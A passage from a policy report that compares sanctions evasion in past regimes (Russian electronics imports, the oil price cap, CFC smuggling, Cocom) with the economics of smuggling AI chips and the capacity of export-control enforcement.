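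Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, followed individual brands through Russian customs records. One American electronics brand had sold to Russia through a trading company in Ireland, though its products came mostly from China. After March 2022, sales from Ireland almost disappeared, and traders in Hong Kong, the Emirates, Turkey, China and Serbia took over. The number of the brand's product types reaching Russia fell from about 60 to 10, then recovered to more than 40 by the end of the year. Across all Western brands, almost a quarter of imports arrived through combinations of product, brand and exporting country that had never appeared in the records before.

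By 2023 resale through neutral countries had replaced about a fifth of Russia's lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Russian buyers replaced another 23% of the lost trade in dual-use goods and 39% in industrial goods by switching to brands from neutral countries, mostly Chinese. Egorov and colleagues find much less switching and attribute nearly all the growth in trade with friendly countries to rerouting. Part of the disagreement may come from their use of unsanctioned goods as a comparison group. If Russians were also switching to Chinese brands for those goods, the comparison would hide the switch.

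A smaller route ran through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia. Exports from the EU and Britain to these countries rose sharply from April 2022, and exports of sanctioned goods rose by an extra 20–45%. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares the exports European countries recorded with the imports the three countries recorded. These matched closely until 2021. In 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods a year were recorded as sent but not as arriving, about half of the abnormal exports. The obvious explanation is that lorries bound for Kazakhstan unloaded in Russia on the way.

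The increase in European exports to the three countries was only about a tenth of the drop in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. For hundreds of product types, however, the route replaced a large share of the lost trade. The same study found little sign that traders disguised banned goods as similar permitted ones, for example by declaring an industrial X-ray machine as a dental one. Because so many neutral countries were available, traders may have found it easier to lie about the destination than about the goods.

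#### What Russia pays

By mid-2023, the prices Russian importers paid for Western-branded products had risen about 25% relative to prices for the same kinds of products under neutral brands. The increase was similar for sanctioned and unsanctioned Western goods, so it seems to reflect the cost of the indirect route more than a reward for breaking the law. It does not look like monopoly profit either, because many newly founded importers entered the trade and the largest ones lost market share. Under the break-even formula, with the freight costs and penalties used in the earlier examples, a 25% markup is profitable only if officials catch fewer than about one shipment in 15.

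Risinger and Hilgenstock report a far higher figure for China, where Russia paid a premium of about 300% on high-priority goods in 2025, or four times what China's other customers paid. Some of the premium reflects what Russia buys, since customs codes lump cheap and expensive items together and Russia was already paying more than others in 2021. Machine tools are the clearest case of a real increase. Russia used to buy most of them in the West and paid only a modest premium for Chinese ones. Now it has few alternatives, and the premium is close to 300%. Machine tools are also the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown since the controls began.

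The same authors find that, across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. The two results differ partly because one compares prices among China's customers and the other uses a world benchmark. The brand study compares more similar goods, so it is the better guide to the cost of evasion, but it stops in 2023, when the Chinese premium was still rising.

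Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) calculate in *Working Around Sanctions* that Russia's overall import price index also rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. They find that Russia's new suppliers were generally cheaper than the old ones, so a switch to more expensive countries does not explain the increase.

#### What enforcement changed

In December 2023 President Biden authorised penalties on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Indian exports to Russia of one tier of components still rose, from an average of at most $10 million a month in 2023 to $69 million in June 2024. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to India's banking association to warn its members. Exports reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Malaysia's exports to Russia of bearings, optics and similar parts peaked at $20 million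 in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

Pressure on banks seems to have worked where customs checks had not, because a bank in Mumbai could lose more business in New York than it can earn from one exporter. Chupilkin and colleagues found that rerouting in Central Asia was significantly weaker for products that usually depend on trade finance. They also found that the missing trade in dual-use goods declined somewhat after the EU restricted their transit through Russia in February 2023.

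The threat has worked much less well on China. The premium Russia pays China did not rise immediately after the December 2023 order, and European governments hesitate to impose major sanctions on Beijing because they fear economic retaliation. Closing the smaller hubs has therefore left Russia more dependent on China, which charges it more and is too large to cut off.

Some recent declines have little to do with Western enforcement. Moscow legalised imports of Western goods without the brand owner's consent in 2022, and these imports fell by nearly 50% in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). Russian officials were planning to take clothing and electronics off the permitted list because they thought other suppliers could replace them. Russian customs officers had also tightened checks, and by November up to 10% of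 the country's imports were stuck at the Kazakh border.

#### Effects on Russian industry

Egorov and colleagues estimate that Russian firms that had relied on imports later banned lost about 14% of their output compared with other firms, and that those in science and technology lost about 20%. The value of the government contracts they won fell by 31%, so the government evidently did not make up their losses with extra orders.

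Russian weapons production still grew. Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and 115 a month by the end of 2023, according to Ukrainian government estimates cited by Bilousova and colleagues. Ukrainian investigators had identified nearly 2,800 foreign parts in captured or destroyed weapons, 95% of them from companies in the sanctioning countries. That share may be too high, because parts with a recognisable brand are easier to trace, but Russia was clearly still getting Western components. Missile production needs few chips compared with a phone factory, and the state can direct scarce parts to it while civilian firms go short.

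### The price cap on Russian oil

With oil, the sanctioning governments wanted Russia to keep selling but earn less. The EU banned most imports of Russian crude in December 2022 and of refined products in February 2023. It had also planned to stop its companies from carrying or insuring Russian oil bound for other countries. According to ESCP Business School (2026), officials feared that this would reduce world supply and raise prices, so the EU and the G7 chose a price cap instead. Shipowners, insurers and banks in the participating countries may handle Russian crude only if the buyer pays no more than a set price, originally $60 a barrel. Most rely on their customers' written statements of what the buyer paid.

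Whether a shipment breaks the cap therefore depends on its price and on who carries it. The cap does not apply to a tanker whose owner, insurer and bank are all outside the participating countries, so Russia and its traders assembled a fleet of such ships. Most are old, and many often change their names, flags and registered owners. KSE Institute estimated in October 2024 that this "shadow fleet" was carrying about 70% of Russia's seaborne oil. Much of this is avoidance, because the cap does not cover the ships. Some sellers also evade the cap, for example by declaring a price below it and recovering the rest through inflated freight charges.

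The EU lowered its price cap on Russian oil to $47.6 a barrel in autumn 2025 and to $44.1 from 1 February 2026, according to the *Sanctions Monitoring Report* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. World prices then rose sharply because of the war in Iran. The table compares the cap with the average export price of Russian oil from *Russia Chartbook* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and Talalaievskyi, 2026).

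| 2026 | EU cap, $ a barrel | Russian export price, $ a barrel | Price minus cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47.6 | 43.7 | −3.9 |
| February | 44.1 | 47.4 | 3.3 |
| March | 44.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 |
| April | 44.1 | 95.1 | 51.0 |

The last column is roughly what a Russian exporter gains per barrel by using a ship outside the cap. In January the average cargo was priced low enough for any European tanker to carry it under the cap. In April a mid-sized tanker carrying 730,000 barrels earned about $37 million more per voyage by ignoring the cap, roughly the price of an ageing tanker of that size. The incentive to avoid a fixed price cap is therefore strongest when the cap would cost Russia the most. Russia's oil export earnings nearly doubled from $9.8 billion in February to $19 billion in March, as Hilgenstock and colleagues report, mostly because the price rose by about 65%.

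Russia has usually sold its oil below the world price since 2022, but the price cap may not be the main reason. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites research that attributes the discount to longer voyages and buyers' bargaining power. Oil from Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports now goes mainly to India instead of Europe, and China and India together take nearly 60% of the country's crude and product exports. The longer voyages and the buyers' bargaining power both result from the EU's refusal to buy, and would exist without a cap.

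Governments have responded by blacklisting individual tankers. The United States added about 180 in January 2025, and the EU's list had reached almost 600 by the end of that year. Blacklisting shrinks the fleet slowly because traders can buy more old ships, but a blacklisted tanker is harder to insure and many ports refuse it. In early 2026 the EU proposed replacing the price cap with a ban on all maritime services for Russian crude, a measure it had rejected in 2022. The cap kept Russian oil on the market but reduced Russia's income much less reliably, and oil and gas still supply 25–30% of the federal budget. Hilgenstock and colleagues report that the budget deficit was still rising in May 2026, despite that spring's higher oil prices.

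### Refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols. Because they destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol and its later amendments. Rich countries had to stop making and importing new CFCs by 1996, and the EU stopped a year earlier. Developing countries had until 2010, and did not have to freeze their output until 1999. For several years, factories in China and India could therefore legally make CFCs that American garages were not allowed to import.

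American demand for CFC-12 outlasted domestic supply because millions of older cars had air conditioners designed for it, and converting one cost several hundred dollars. The government had also taxed CFCs since 1990 to discourage their use. By 1995 the tax was $5.35 a pound, or about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder, several times what the gas cost abroad. Smugglers could therefore profit by avoiding the tax even before the import ban took effect.

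The Montreal Protocol left two loopholes. Countries could still trade in recycled CFCs, and a laboratory cannot easily distinguish purified used gas from new gas, so smugglers labelled new gas as recycled. Companies could also ship new CFCs through a rich country to a poor one, and some of those cargoes never left the port city. Russia, which missed its deadline to stop production, was a large source of smuggled CFCs. In the mid-1990s, customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value.

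CFC smuggling into the United States was estimated at roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year at its peak, with amounts of the same order for Europe. Industry estimates put the black market at up to a fifth of the CFCs then in use worldwide. Chemical companies had an interest in high estimates because smuggled CFCs undercut the substitutes they were selling. Even the upper estimate for the United States is under 7% of the roughly 300,000 tonnes the country consumed in 1986.

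American agencies set up a joint task force, and prosecutors won convictions for tax fraud and smuggling. That made smuggling CFCs riskier, but the trade probably declined mainly because demand and supply both shrank. Car makers had switched to another refrigerant by the mid-1990s, so the number of old air conditioners fell every year. Donors paid Russia to close its CFC plants, which it did in 2000. A fund financed by rich countries made similar agreements with China and India in 1999, and China stopped most production in 2007, ahead of its deadline. In 2000 the EU also banned the sale and use of new CFCs. Inspectors no longer had to prove that a cylinder had entered illegally, because having it for sale was an offence.

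Some smuggling continued. The UN Environment Programme estimated the illegal trade at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes in 2006. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of another CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently resumed production in secret, and emissions fell again after this was exposed. The treaty has still eliminated about 99% of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering.

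### Cocom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (Cocom) began work in Paris in 1950. Its members were the United States, most other NATO countries and, from 1952, Japan. In its early years Cocom divided industrial goods into three lists: those that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, those that they would sell only in limited quantities, and those whose sales they would report to each other. Cocom had no treaty, and each government enforced the common lists through its own laws.

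The members also kept a stricter list for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, arguing in part that China could get the same goods through its Soviet allies. They had done little except let the Soviet Union resell goods to China.

Members could ask each other for exceptions, which required unanimous consent. In the 1970s they made hundreds of requests a year, many on behalf of American companies, and rarely refused one. The United States took a much harder line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

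Few prices of goods smuggled past Cocom controls became public, so the gap between smuggled and legal prices is mostly unknown. The smuggling routes look similar to those used for AI chips. In November 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer that a German dealer, Richard Müller, was trying to send to the Soviet Union. He had obtained it through a South African company that looked like an ordinary customer.

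#### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold four nine-axis milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s without using a transshipment hub. The machines could shape large ship propellers, and smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. Cocom's lists barred the sale, so the companies told their governments they were exporting simpler equipment. The first contract was worth about $17 million.

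A former employee of the Japanese trading company that had arranged the deal wrote to Cocom in December 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the public learned of the sale only in 1987, about four years after the first machines arrived. A Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, less than 0.1% of the contract, and gave two managers suspended sentences. The political consequences were far greater. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and the US Congress barred the two guilty companies from the American market for three years. Japan then increased the maximum penalties and hired more licensing staff.

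The sale probably helped the shipyard, but nobody has shown by how much. American officials blamed the machines for a new generation of quiet Soviet submarines, and some estimated that regaining the lost advantage would cost billions of dollars. But Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines were in use, and an American spy ring had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Norwegian police also found that companies in several other Cocom countries had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines in the 1970s.

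#### How long was the delay?

Cocom aimed to keep the Soviet bloc behind, so delay is the right measure of its success. The Soviet Ryad computers, which copied IBM's System/360, appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. In the mid-1980s US officials estimated that espionage and illegal purchases had helped narrow the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade.

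Cocom's controls were not the only cause of these lags. Soviet planners rewarded factories for output more than for new products, and copying a finished design meant starting years late even with every part available. It is hard to estimate how much the controls added, because no similar planned economy could buy Western chips freely. Perhaps the best evidence that they mattered is how much effort Soviet intelligence put into getting round them. The controls also cost the countries that imposed them. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a US National Academy of Sciences report, estimated that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985, mostly in lost sales.

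### Tariffs and trade through Hong Kong

The four regimes are poor tests of how evasion responds to the price gap, because each has only a few gaps to compare and many other things changed at once. Tariffs offer a better test, because a country may charge 5% on one product and 40% on the next, and the same customs officers and traders deal with both.

In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The share of exports missing from China's figures was larger for products with higher taxes. An extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion, so a product taxed at 30% would have a reporting gap about a third larger than one taxed at 20%. Traders also declared highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower rates.

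Fisman, Peter Moustakerski and Wei then studied why so much trade goes through Hong Kong. In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008) they found that foreign exporters sent a larger share of their goods through Hong Kong when China's tariff on those goods was higher, although the route gave no legal tax advantage. Lower transport costs could not explain this. They interpreted it as evidence that Hong Kong traders specialised in getting goods past Chinese customs cheaply, so foreign companies gained more from using them when tariffs were higher. Chupilkin and colleagues place their work on Central Asia in the same line of research, and both they and Epoch AI, in its estimate of the servers missing between Malaysia and China, use the same comparison of two countries' records.

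The 3% figure describes ordinary Chinese tariffs in the late 1990s and does not extend to sanctions. Compounded over the 300-point premium that Russia pays in China, it would predict about 7,000 times as much evasion. A trader who cheats on a tariff also risks much less than one who breaks an export ban, and is usually moving goods that anyone may own. The studies support the claims that evasion rises with the price gap and that hubs attract trade because of their specialists as well as their location. They provide little evidence of how much evasion rises when the gap is several times the lawful price.

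### How much leakage each regime could tolerate

| Regime | Who remained free to trade | Price gap | Main way round | Size of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics for Russia | Sellers in neutral countries | About 25% on Western brands; up to 300% on Chinese supplies | Resale through China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the Emirates and Central Asia | About half of lost imports replaced by 2023 |
| Oil price cap | Ships and insurers outside the participating countries | From nothing to $51 a barrel in early 2026 | Shadow fleet; false prices | About 70% of seaborne oil by mid-2024 |
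| Refrigerants | Factories in developing countries | Several times the foreign price | False labels; cargoes diverted in transit | Up to 7% of former US consumption |
| Cocom | Neutral countries; members with exceptions | Mostly unknown | Front companies; false descriptions; espionage | Unknown |

In the cases with records, buyers and sellers adapted quickly. New routes into Russia through Central Asia opened within two to four months of sanctions. Traders relied on paperwork stating a destination, a price or the age of a gas, which officials could not easily check. The schemes usually failed because of a company with a lot to lose, such as an Indian bank, or an insider who talked, and less often because of border seizures.

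The regimes differ most in how much damage each leaked unit does. A tonne of smuggled CFCs harms the ozone layer as much as any other tonne, so cutting use by more than 90% achieved most of the treaty's aim. A few milling machines can shape propellers for decades, and engineers can learn to copy a computer from a single example. Cocom could therefore stop nearly all trade in an item and still fail to protect the technology. The electronics controls fall between these two cases. They have made Russian industry poorer and less productive but have not stopped missile factories from getting the parts they need. The oil cap tolerated leakage by design because it was meant to keep oil flowing, but the tankers operating outside it also let Russia collect the full gain when prices rose.

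Only the refrigerant treaty set a date for the unrestricted countries to stop as well, and it paid their factories to close. The difference between countries that smugglers exploited in the 1990s was therefore due to end. China has not committed to stop selling machine tools to Russia, and India has not committed to stop buying Russian oil, so those price gaps will last as long as the sanctions do.

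## How AI chips differ from oil, refrigerants and other bulk goods

Critics of licensing tiers often argue that AI chips are like oil, refrigerants and other goods, and that tiers on chips will therefore lead to black markets, as tiers on those goods did.

The first premise is broadly right, although the leaks ranged from a few per cent of former consumption for refrigerants to most of the seaborne trade for Russian oil. Smugglers have already taken AI chips to China, so the analogy isn't needed to show that smuggling can happen. It is more useful for predicting how large the trade could become and whether enforcement could shrink it. That depends on the second premise, especially on the properties that decide whether smuggling is profitable: the cost of moving the goods, the chance of getting caught and the price gap.

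Supporters of controls think the second premise is wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives their usual reasons for governing AI through computing power. Computing power is detectable, because training a model takes a lot of electricity and equipment, and excludable, because governments can keep chips from particular buyers. It is also quantifiable, but so is oil, so the comparison depends mainly on the first two properties.

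### Few makers, many resellers

The supply of AI chips is far more concentrated than that of oil, which comes from wells in dozens of countries, or of CFCs, which several governments still let their factories make in the 1990s. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, at least 80% of it on Nvidia's. That share is somewhat too high, because Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to produce. But until recently neither company sold its chips to outsiders, so smugglers had few alternatives to Nvidia.

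Whether the makers have to follow the controls matters more than how many makers there are. Nvidia and TSMC have to follow American export law, so officials can stop a sale before the chip leaves the factory. They had no such power over Russian oil, which Russia wanted to sell above the price cap and could ship on its own fleet. Closing the CFC plants took years of payments from rich countries.

The advantage fades after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors, such as Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, that supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald do not think anyone could follow every chip through that network. Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. They must ask questions when they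 see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. US officials may need a foreign government's help to see the records of a reseller in that country.

### Serial numbers

Once a trader has blended Russian crude with other oil, it is hard to tell where any one barrel came from. CFC smugglers only had to label new gas as recycled. But AI chips and servers have individual serial numbers, so Gigabyte could match a system in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer.

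A serial number is useful only if somebody has a list of where each chip should be, and BIS has no such list. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received in total, not how many are in its data centre now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators in the Earthmade case and others had to reconstruct the chips' route from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

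*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes requiring a licence for every sale of a high-end AI chip, which would identify the chip, the recipient and any planned transfers. Officials would also verify that old chips were scrapped, much as they do for chemical and nuclear materials, so that nobody could secretly resell them. Even a complete register would be reliable only if each identifying number matched its chip, and some of the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried false numbers.

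For now, serial numbers mostly help after the event, by making a prosecution more likely once the chips have arrived.

### Value for weight

The Earthmade order, as the Los Angeles Times reported it, was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. The weight of those particular servers is not public. An eight-chip H100 server that Nvidia sells under its own name weighs 130 kilograms, or 170 in its packaging, according to Nvidia (2024). Lenovo makes a lighter one, at about 103 kilograms. At Nvidia's packed weight:

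7,600,000 ÷ 27 ÷ 170.45 ≈ $1,650 a kilogram

Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, closed at $92.94 a barrel on 3 December 2026, according to The Business Times' *Oil settles US$2 per barrel lower as market weighs mounting supply* (2026). A barrel weighs about 136 kilograms, so:

92.94 ÷ 136 ≈ $0.68 a kilogram

The packed server is worth about 2,400 times as much as the same weight of oil. All 27 servers, worth $7.6 million, would weigh 4.6 tonnes, and one lorry could carry them. Oil of the same value would weigh about 11,000 tonnes and fill a ninth of a mid-sized tanker.

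Smugglers care about the price gap per kilogram. In April 2026 a Russian exporter gained about $0.38 a kilogram by selling oil above the price cap. An American CFC smuggler in 1995 could save about $12 a kilogram in tax. The markups on the two large H100 orders of 2024 work out to roughly $490 and $1,240 per kilogram of packed server. Air freight usually costs a few dollars a kilogram, so it hardly affects a chip smuggler's profit. Front companies and false papers probably cost much more.

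Smugglers can also ship the board that holds the eight H100s without the rest of the server. The board weighs 24 kilograms, according to NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, about as much as a full suitcase. At Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000 a chip, its chips would cost $224,000, or about $9,300 per kilogram of board. The buyer would need to find a suitable chassis, processors, fans and power supplies.

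Individual chips are even easier to hide. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a think-tank report reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024), calculates that 609 H100s fit in one small freight box. At the report's price of about $40,000 each, they would be worth about $24 million. Satellites can track an oil tanker, but to find these chips, customs officers would have to open the right box.

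Many of the alleged chip smugglers declared the goods openly and lied about the user, so hiding them has mattered less so far than might be expected. Chips' high value for their weight lets smugglers change routes cheaply, since almost any airport will do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that smuggling had appeared in South-east Asia after the United States put controls on Central Asia and the Middle East, and that new controls would probably push it on to India, Latin America or elsewhere in Asia. Oil traders need ports and tankers, so they cannot change routes nearly as easily.

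### What a two-year delay costs

A refinery uses a barrel of oil once, so a country that depends on smuggled oil needs a constant supply. An AI chip works for years, but newer chips overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers get for each dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate in November 2026. Over two years it compounds to:

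1.49 × 1.49 ≈ 2.2

If a company pays $10 million for chips and receives them two years late, an unrestricted rival could by then buy the same computing power for about $4.5 million. The company therefore has 55% less computing power than its money could have bought at that point, or 46% to 64% less using Epoch AI's range. Its chips would also need about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading systems improved their performance per watt by 34% a year.

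Growth varied widely around this average. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. A delay between two generations reduces a chip's relative value only slightly, while one that spans a new generation can reduce it by more than half. These figures are a rough guide to any particular purchase because they describe the average chip that customers bought and count only arithmetic speed.

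The same rate turns a smuggler's markup into a delay. If a buyer pays k times the American price, the equivalent delay in years is:

ln k ÷ ln 1.49

A buyer who pays double the normal price for smuggled chips gets the performance per dollar that was available 1.7 years earlier. In early December 2026, Shenzhen dealers were asking 2.5 to 4 times the normal price for B300 servers, which equals a delay of 2.3 to 3.5 years. The chips are still modern, so a company with enough money can train the same models as its American rivals.

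Obsolescence helps enforcers because chips smuggled in the past matter less each year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If smugglers moved the same amount of computing power every year, their share of the new supply would fall by 60% annually. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year. If smuggled chips improved at that pace, smugglers would still have to move about 1.6 times as many each year to keep their share.

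Impatient buyers will pay more for chips. A customer that waits a year for a licence loses about a third of what its money could have bought, so even honest companies have a reason to look for a faster supplier. Operators that upgrade also sell their old servers, many of which are still fast enough to need a licence for export to China.

### Power, software and repair

Unlike oil or refrigerant, which can be kept in a tank or cylinder, an AI server needs a data centre. Nvidia says its H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and needs strong airflow for cooling. The server has eight adapters for connecting to other servers, but the buyer must supply the cables.

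These needs make a large cluster easy to notice. Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to Pilz and colleagues. The 27 Earthmade servers would use up to 275 kilowatts, about as much as 230 households, and nobody would notice them in an industrial district. American officials would find it hard to act against even a visible cluster once the chips are in China. Power needs are a more useful clue in a hub, as in the officials' complaint about OBON's orders.

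Losing repairs and support is a smaller obstacle. Nvidia's server comes with its software installed and three years of standard support, though a smuggler's customer presumably cannot use the support. Harithas contrasts AI chips, which need "little to no post-sales support", with the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, which cost about $350 million each, take 13 truck-sized containers to ship and need a great deal of support from their maker. This may understate how much support big clusters need, but the lack of support has not stopped the trade.

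### Substitutes and renting

A refinery can usually replace one country's oil with another's, and car makers switched to a new refrigerant within a few years. AI chips have weaker substitutes, so smugglers can charge high prices. However, *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) projects that Chinese factories will produce millions of high-end AI dies in 2026.

Some critics therefore compare AI chips to drones, satellites and encryption instead. Lewis, in *H200*, argues that American limits on exporting these encouraged other countries to make their own, and that foreign suppliers advertised their products as free of US controls. He thought the AI Diffusion Rule would have the same effect. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) also predicted that countries in the rule's middle tier would turn to other suppliers, including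 China. Both predictions remain untested. Good substitutes would reduce smuggling, so the critics' objection that the controls would lose their purpose does not support the claim that tiers breed black markets.

Renting chips remotely has no real equivalent among bulk goods. A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia, whereas oil has to be shipped to Beijing before it can be burned there. The nearest parallel might be a country that bans CFCs but imports frozen food from a plant that still uses them. Serial numbers don't help enforcers here, because a trained model carries no mark of the chips that produced it.

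Renting AI chips makes it easier to avoid the rules, but the chips stay in a building that inspectors may be able to visit, and the operator can cut the customer off. Enforcers usually cannot recover a smuggled server.

### Closer comparisons

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares controls on AI with earlier American limits on encryption and satellites, and describes the AI Diffusion Rule as a descendant of Cocom. Encryption is a better comparison for AI models than for chips. Anyone can copy encryption software or a published AI model for free, but each additional chip has to be made in a factory.

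The microchips that reach Russia's arms industry resemble AI chips more than bulk goods do. They are small and valuable, and Western companies designed many of them. But ordinary microchips rarely have individual serial numbers, thousands of dealers sell them, and a missile factory needs relatively few. AI chips are easier to trace, and a company training a large model needs thousands of them.

Serial numbers are more useful when buyers care about them, as they do with aircraft parts. Airlines want to know the history of an engine part because a bad one can cause a crash, and regulators require the papers. Some forgeries still get through, and in 2023 airlines in several countries had to remove parts that AOG Technics, a small London dealer, had sold with false certificates. But buyers helped to expose that fraud, whereas the final buyer of a smuggled AI chip has a strong incentive to keep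 quiet.

Machine tools, like AI chips, have serial numbers, and Russia has few substitutes for the ones it buys from China. The main difference is that machine tools remain useful for longer, which could be decades for the Leningrad shipyard's milling machines.

Parts for nuclear centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, may be the best comparison for AI chips. In 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of these parts to Libya. A Malaysian company had made the parts, which went through Dubai, and said it had not known their purpose. A single centrifuge is of little use. A country needs roughly 5,000 of an early design to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, about the same order of magnitude as the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

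A smuggler's order for AI chips is hard to spot among the many lawful ones, whereas a large order for uranium centrifuges attracts attention because few ordinary companies have any use for them. Enforcers benefit, however, from the fact that older chips become less useful as rival AI developers gain computing power. Old centrifuges remain dangerous because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not change.

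AI chips look easier to control than oil or CFCs at the factory, but harder to control in transit. Smuggling has been substantial so far despite the advantages chips offer for enforcement. However, BIS made little use of these advantages under the existing controls, since it had no register of chips and, until recently, required no licence for sales to the main hubs. The amount of smuggling so far is therefore weak evidence about what stricter tracking could achieve.

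| Property | Oil and refrigerants | AI chips | Closest comparison | Whom the chips' property helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Wells in dozens of countries; CFC plants outside the ban | At least 80% of spending goes to Nvidia | Centrifuge parts | Enforcer, until the first resale |
| Identity | Easy to blend or relabel | Individual serial numbers but no register | Aircraft parts | Enforcer, mostly after the event |
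| Price per kilogram | $0.68 for crude oil | $1,650 for a packed H100 server; $9,300 for the board alone | Microchips for Russia | Smuggler |
| Price gap per kilogram | About $0.38 for oil in April 2026; $12 for CFCs in 1995 | $490–1,240 for H100 servers in 2024 | Microchips for Russia | Smuggler |
| Life in use | Oil burns once; refrigerant lasts until it leaks | Years, but a two-year delay costs 55% of the performance a buyer could have had | No close match | Enforcer against old leaks; smuggler when buyers are in a hurry |
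| Quantity that matters | Every tonne counts about equally | Thousands in one cluster for training | Centrifuge parts | Enforcer |
| Power, software and repair | Little beyond storage | Up to 10.2 kilowatts a server, plus cooling, networking and spare parts | Machine tools | Enforcer, mainly in hubs |
| Substitutes | Oil from other countries; newer refrigerants | Weaker, mostly Chinese chips | Machine tools | Smuggler |
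| Use at a distance | None | Over a network | No close match | Buyers avoiding the rules, though operators can cut them off |

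## Inspections, penalties and checking where a chip is

Officials can discourage smuggling by catching more of it or by raising the penalties. A front company in a vacant office has little to lose from a fine, so it is deterred mainly by the chance that officials will seize its goods. A server maker or a bank with a large American business has much more to lose, so even a small chance of a penalty can change what it does.

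### People and money

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026 to pay for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of controlled good. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave BIS short. For comparison, prosecutors say Super Micro's Thai customer diverted servers worth at least $510 million in a few weeks.

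An end-use check is a visit or inquiry by officials to confirm that exported goods are in the place the buyer declared and are being used as declared. BIS carried out about 1,500 checks on all kinds of goods in its 2023 fiscal year. In 2024 it had roughly 150 special agents and about a dozen officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of South-east Asia and Australasia.

BIS makes very few checks compared with the number of chips sold. Epoch AI puts AI chip sales at about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, and at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, 6 to 8 million chips are sold a year. Nobody publishes how many go to countries where officials worry about diversion. If one in ten did, there would be 400 to 530 such chips for every check BIS made in 2023, even if all those checks had been on AI chips.

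The task is easier than it looks from that ratio, because the chips end up in large groups. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, 55 of which were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Visiting all 55 four times a year would take 220 checks, about 15% of the 2023 total, and many of those buildings probably contain no controlled chips. One officer visiting one site every working day could almost do this.

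The harder problem is knowing what the officer should find there, since BIS has no register of where each chip should be.

### What a violation costs

A court can imprison someone for up to 20 years for each deliberate violation of the export rules. BIS can also fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction without a criminal trial. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million, roughly twice the value of the machines it had sent through its Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei.

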